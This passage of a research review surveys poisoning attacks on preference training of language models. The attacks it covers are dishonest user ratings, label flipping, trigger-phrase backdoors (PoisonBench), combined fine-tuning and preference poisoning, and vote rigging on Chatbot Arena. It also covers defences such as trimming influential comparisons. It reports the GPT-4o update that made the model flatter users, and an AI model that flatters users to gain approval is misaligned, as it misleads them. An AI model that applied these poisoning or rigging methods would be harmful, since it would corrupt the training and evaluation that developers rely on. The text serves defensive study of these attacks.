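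The two-option questions also make the language model look more like the agent on the grid, which always chooses from a fixed list. A model can prefer a false option to a true one and still rarely write the false claim unprompted. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions instead, the model gave its original answers about the invented animal and the news. This held for datasets of up to 5,000 examples with up to 40% from the attacker. With 10,000 examples, half from the attacker, the model gave false answers 16% of the time.

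An attack on computer code worked much better. The attacker rewarded programs that skip a security check when connecting to a server, and with 200 such examples the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of its free-form solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows than to replace what it believes. The drift penalty would also make the code attack easier than replacing a belief, since programs that skip this check are common and the starting model probably already writes some.

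When the researchers put false answers to the ordinary questions directly into the training data, which a user can't do, the model gave the false claim in 97% of two-option questions and 93% of open ones. Preference training can therefore teach new "facts", but what the model learns from an attacker's odd requests carries over only partly to normal questions. The training method also matters. With direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the same data, the model gave the false claim in about 11% of two-option questions and 5% of open ones. Hillel and colleagues describe these effects as comparable to those of the first method, but on two-option questions they are several times smaller.

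### Attackers who change the collected comparisons

Unlike an ordinary user, a rater or someone who breaks into a rater's account can change the labels in a dataset of comparisons. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a language model and on simulated control tasks, so its results allow a direct comparison between the two. The attacker could flip a limited share of the labels but couldn't change the behaviours that people compared. The aim was to make the reward model rank one outcome above the others, and the researchers chose the outcome that a reward model trained on unaltered labels scored lowest.

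| Task | Labels flipped | Share of other outcomes ranked below the target |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, safety of responses | 0.3% | 100% |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 5% | over 60% |
| Hopper | 10% | about 90% |
| Walker and Reacher, two other simulated robots | 10% | just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% |

The language model looks far easier to mislead, but Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the dataset. Its roughly 30,000 comparisons draw on a limited set of prompts and responses, many of them identical, so an attacker can find the comparisons that involve the target or its near copies and flip about 90 of them. The trajectories in the control tasks came from a random policy and had fewer close copies. The language result also comes from a single run because of the computation required, while the others are averages over five.

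The size of the attacker's goal explains some of the gap between these figures and the grid. Making *down* look best everywhere on the grid requires flipping about 7.4% of all answers. An attacker who targets a single off-centre square has to change only answers about the four rival moves in that square. If P2R queries all 205 reachable combinations equally often, that is less than 0.2% of the answers, close to the 0.3% in the language test. If a study reports only the share of false answers, a narrow attack can look more powerful than a broad one.

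In the control tasks, Wu and colleagues tested only the reward model, but here they also trained a language model on the poisoned reward model. The attack was meant to promote a randomly chosen response that a model trained on honest labels would pick less than 1% of the time. The language model picked that response 93% of the time when 1% of the labels were flipped, and 99% of the time when 5% were flipped. The drift penalty gave no real protection, presumably because the response's false lead in reward was large.

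They also found that simpler reward models were harder to mislead. In a test on product reviews, the attack had to corrupt 5% of the labels to succeed completely against a neural network and 10% against a linear model. Theories of robust learning, including those behind RCDB and Ni and Lai's algorithm, usually assume linear rewards, so experiments that follow them may understate the danger to neural networks.

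Existing defences made little difference for the language model at 0.3%. The researchers tried removing comparisons with unusual features, removing those that fitted a first reward model worst, and training with ALIBI, a method that uses randomised labels to limit the influence of any single label. If an attacker flips every comparison involving a group of near-identical responses, the false labels agree with one another, so a filter that looks for disagreement has little to detect. ALIBI worked better on product reviews with 10% of labels flipped, where it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60%.

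Wu and colleagues recommend spreading annotation over more people. They point to a dataset of about 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 annotators, in which four malicious annotators could control nearly 6% of the data. That is far above 0.3%, but an annotator who receives pairs at random can't choose the ones that matter. With 70 annotators and 90 useful comparisons, each annotator would see one or two of them. An attack with so few flips therefore requires access to the whole dataset, many accomplices, or some way to choose which pairs to judge. In the control tasks, the attack's success fell only gradually as the researchers reduced the share of data the attacker could see and change, but they didn't run this test on the language model.

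They also suggest collecting several answers to each question and taking the majority, which is the repeated-comparison feedback that P2R uses. For a language model, this means paying several people to judge the same pair, so a fixed budget covers fewer different pairs.

### The starting model matters more than its size

Most of these results come from one or two models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the same attacks on 21 models, training each with DPO. In one attack, they altered 3% of the comparisons by adding a short, harmless-looking phrase to the prompt and making the preferred response mention a particular company or political subject. They then measured how much more often the poisoned model mentioned that company or subject when the phrase was present than a cleanly trained model did.

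Averaged over four subjects, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models weren't reliably less vulnerable. The increase was 12 points for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 67 for the 7-billion version, but the larger Qwen 1.5 model was more vulnerable than the smaller one. The increase could also vary widely between subjects for the same model. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 mentioned Trump 96 points more often but Tesla only 4 points more often. When the phrase was absent, almost all the models mentioned the subjects about as often as cleanly trained ones, so ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the change.

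A test on one model with one target can thus give almost any result. A toy study avoids this more easily because the researcher can repeat the attack with every target in a few hours.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked at what the model has learned before preference training. Developers usually train a model on example answers first, then on comparisons between answers. The researchers corrupted a few of the example answers so that the model complied with harmful requests when a certain phrase appeared, and they flipped some of the comparisons that contained the phrase. They tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

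Honest preference training removed the harmful behaviour almost completely, so a developer who checked only for corrupted examples would have concluded that this stage reliably fixed the problem. The effect of false comparisons alone depended on the training method. On the smallest model, DPO produced the harmful behaviour nearly every time when 2% of the comparisons were flipped. With a separate reward model and PPO, flipping 5% had little effect. Combining corrupted examples with false comparisons produced the behaviour with both methods, even at levels where each alone did little. For DPO on the smallest model, it was enough to corrupt 0.5% of the example refusals, about 22 answers, and flip 1% of the comparisons.

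The difference between PPO and DPO makes sense if the main obstacle is exploration. PPO updates the model based on the responses it writes, so a false reward for harmful answers has no effect until the model writes some, which corrupted examples lead it to do. DPO trains on responses already in the dataset, so it can reinforce ones the model would hardly ever write itself. Wu and colleagues succeeded with PPO at 1%, but they chose which labels to flip and promoted one particular response.

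In contrast to the experiments, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) conclude in a theoretical paper, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, that DPO becomes harder to mislead, relative to RLHF with a reward model, as the attacker's target moves away from the starting model. Their analysis assumes that RLHF always finds the best policy for the learned reward, but in practice PPO has difficulty finding behavior that the starting model rarely produces. Their attacker can also add comparisons with any features, whereas Sanderson and colleagues flipped randomly chosen comparisons. The two results don't contradict each other, but the experiments are a better guide for choosing a training method for its robustness.

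### How many false comparisons are enough?

Nika and colleagues also ask how many comparisons an attacker has to add to a dataset to produce a chosen policy. They assume that the policy and the rewards depend on known features through a set of weights. If the attacker writes the entire dataset, the answer for DPO is, apart from a small tolerance and rounding,

λ × (distance from starting model to target)² / 0.278

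where λ is the strength of a penalty on changes to the weights, and the distance is between the weights of the two policies. With λ = 1 and a distance of 10, the attacker needs 360 comparisons. Doubling the distance quadruples the number. This is the drift penalty again, now expressed as a cost to the attacker.

The theoretical bounds are much less informative once the dataset also contains honest comparisons. The lower bound for DPO is the formula above minus the number of honest comparisons, so with 2,000 honest comparisons it falls below zero and rules nothing out. For RLHF with a reward model, the paper gives only upper bounds. Under one of them, with λ = 1, weights of length 1 and 2,000 honest comparisons, about 14,400 false comparisons would be enough, though far fewer might also be.

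*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang et al.) cites this work as showing that an attacker needs to add false comparisons in proportion to the size of the original dataset. That would reassure a developer with a lot of data, but an upper bound on the number needed can't show that fewer wouldn't be enough. The experiments with user ratings suggest the claim doesn't hold for subjects that the honest data doesn't cover.

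In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest number of label flips an attacker needs to produce a given reward model. They use the fact that, if the features are fixed, the flips influence training only through their combined effect on the features. Suppose a reward model on the grid records only the direction of each move. A false answer about moving right then has the same effect in every square, so the attacker can flip whichever answers are easiest to change and leave out flips that cancel each other. If the model has a separate estimate for each square, the attacker can't substitute an answer from one square for an answer from another.

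If the attacker can change how often each comparison goes one way, a computer can find the smallest set of flips by solving a standard optimisation problem. In practice, the attacker has to round the solution to whole flips, which weakens the result slightly. In simulations, the method reduced the number of flips needed once the dataset had roughly five times as many comparisons as the reward model had features, so large datasets give an attacker more ways to reach the same result.

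The researchers then applied it to an existing attack that makes models write longer answers by flipping 5% of the labels. They trained three models with DPO on three datasets:

- With 3,820 comparisons, fewer than the number of training examples needed to exceed the models' features, the method saved nothing.
- With 73,907 comparisons, it saved 8% to 13% of the flips.
- With 160,800 comparisons, it saved 20% to 30%.

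On the largest dataset, the reduced attack used about 5,600 flips instead of 8,000 for the smallest model. But it made that model's answers only 27% longer, rather than the 55% under the full attack, so part of the reduction came from accepting a weaker effect. The effect weakened less for the two larger models. These reductions in flips are also modest compared with the differences between the 21 models in *PoisonBench*.

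Both calculations use simplified models. Yang and colleagues show that each flip shifts DPO training by a fixed amount, but only for policies that depend on fixed features. For a general neural network, they show that the shift depends on the model's current state. An attacker who calculates the best flips before training therefore has only an approximation, which gets worse as the model changes.

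A developer can use the same calculation to defend against flips. The size of a flip's effect doesn't depend on which response won, so the developer can compute it for every comparison without knowing which answers are false. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes two methods based on this. One removes the K comparisons whose flips would have the largest effect, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. The other keeps every comparison but gives the most influential ones less weight. Like RCDB, neither method tries to identify false answers.

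The drawback of trimming is that the influential comparisons it removes are those between very different responses, from which the model also learns the most. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, K is 200, the 200 most influential flips each have an effect of 0.2, and all the others have an effect of 0.1. Without a defence, the attacker can shift the average training direction by at most 200 × 0.2 / 10,000 = 0.004. After trimming, the remaining flips can shift it by at most about 0.002. But removing the 200 comparisons can itself shift the direction by up to 0.006, even if every answer is honest, so the guaranteed limit on the total shift is 0.008.

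The explicit bound for trimming contains the simple bound for ordinary DPO as one of its terms, so it is always weaker and can't show that trimming helps. Trimming helps when the removed comparisons mostly agree with the rest, so that losing them changes little, and when the attacker has targeted them. The paper's experiments on three datasets are consistent with this, since full removal is most useful when the flips are concentrated on the influential pairs. The developer also has to guess K, and setting it too high lowers accuracy even without an attack.

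### Two cases outside the laboratory

The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users is one such case. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI, its automated evaluations before release looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the other results. It had no release test for flattery. The user trial measured approval, which the ratings had also trained the model to seek, so it was unlikely to reveal that seeking approval was the problem.

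If those checks missed a change that affected conversations on every subject, a false claim that an attacker planted about one obscure subject would be even harder to catch. General knowledge scores, which barely moved in the experiments of Hillel and colleagues, wouldn't reveal it either.

Public rankings of language models are a second case. On Chatbot Arena, users see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, and the site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. The votes resemble the comparisons in RLHF, but they rank finished models instead of training one.

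To rig the votes on a leaderboard, an attacker first has to find out which model wrote which answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues identified the model correctly more than 95% of the time. Using a simulated copy of the voting site, they estimated that about a thousand votes could change a model's position on the leaderboard if there were no protection against automated voting. They worked with the site's developers on defences that make such an attack more expensive.

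The Bradley-Terry formula gives the effect of the votes. Suppose a model has won half of its 3,000 comparisons against opponents of equal strength, and a rigger adds 300 votes, all in its favour. Its win rate rises to 54.5%, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(1.2), or 0.18. That is about 32 points on the ranking's scale, enough to overtake any model that was ahead by less than that.

The rigger also has to wait for the target to appear. With about 190 models and two in each comparison, a given model appears in roughly 1% of comparisons, so collecting 300 votes on it would take nearly 30,000 attempts. Min, Pang and colleagues, in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), got around this by also rigging votes between other models. The ranking fits all the models' scores together, so these votes can change the target's position too, for instance by lowering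 a close rival. In tests on about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred new votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

Both studies simulated the rigging, so neither shows that anyone has done it on the live site. They do show that hiding the models' names is a weak defence. An attacker on RLHF has an even easier task, because a user of a particular chatbot already knows which model wrote the reply.

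### Which tests were online?

Among the studies with an attacker, Sanderson and colleagues' comes closest to online training, because its second stage starts from the model damaged in the first. But the second-stage comparisons come from a fixed public dataset, so the damaged model never influences what people compare. In their experiments and those of Wu and colleagues, the model writes new responses during PPO, but a frozen reward model scores them. The other studies that attacked language models trained them once, on data assembled beforehand.

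| Test | Source of false or skewed feedback | New feedback on the updated model? |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on the grid | An attacker who rewrites answers | Yes |
| Hillel and colleagues | One user who rates replies dishonestly | No |
| Wu and colleagues | An attacker who flips chosen labels | No |
| Fu and colleagues | An attacker who alters prompts and responses | No |
| Sanderson and colleagues | An attacker at one or more stages | No |
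| Kusaka and colleagues | An attacker who flips chosen labels | No |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users who reward harmful replies | Yes, in several rounds |
| Hahm and colleagues | The model's own habit of pairing good answers with a keyword | Yes, in five rounds |

None of these language-model tests combined an attacker pursuing a chosen target with fresh feedback on each new version of the model, though research from 2026 has come closer. The last study in the table, on alignment tampering, involves repeated rounds but no attacker. The experiment with simulated users comes closer still, but those users followed their own tastes and weren't trying to reach a target.

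The loop could make such an attack either stronger or weaker. After the first update, the model would give the false answer more often, so the attacker could collect examples of it more easily. But honest users would also see the false answer, and some would dislike it, which could correct the model. On the grid, P2R's stored estimates prevent this correction.

Honest users may also be slow to correct the false answer. Suppose 1,000 of them ask the attacker's question between two updates, the model gives the false answer to 160, and one user in a hundred leaves a rating. The developer then receives one or two dislikes, against 200 likes from the attacker. If 100,000 honest users asked the question, there would be about 160 dislikes, which is close to the attacker's 200 likes. The outcome would depend on how many users ask the question and how many of them can recognise the answer as false.

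An experiment could measure this with an open model of about seven billion parameters. One group of runs would receive all the attacker's ratings in a single batch. A second would receive the same number spread over five rounds, with honest simulated users rating each new version of the model. A third would go through the five rounds with no attacker, because the keyword experiment showed that a model can drift over several rounds without one. The experiment would also need several targets and several starting models, because the results in *PoisonBench* varied so much, and it should measure free-form answers as well as answers to two-option questions.
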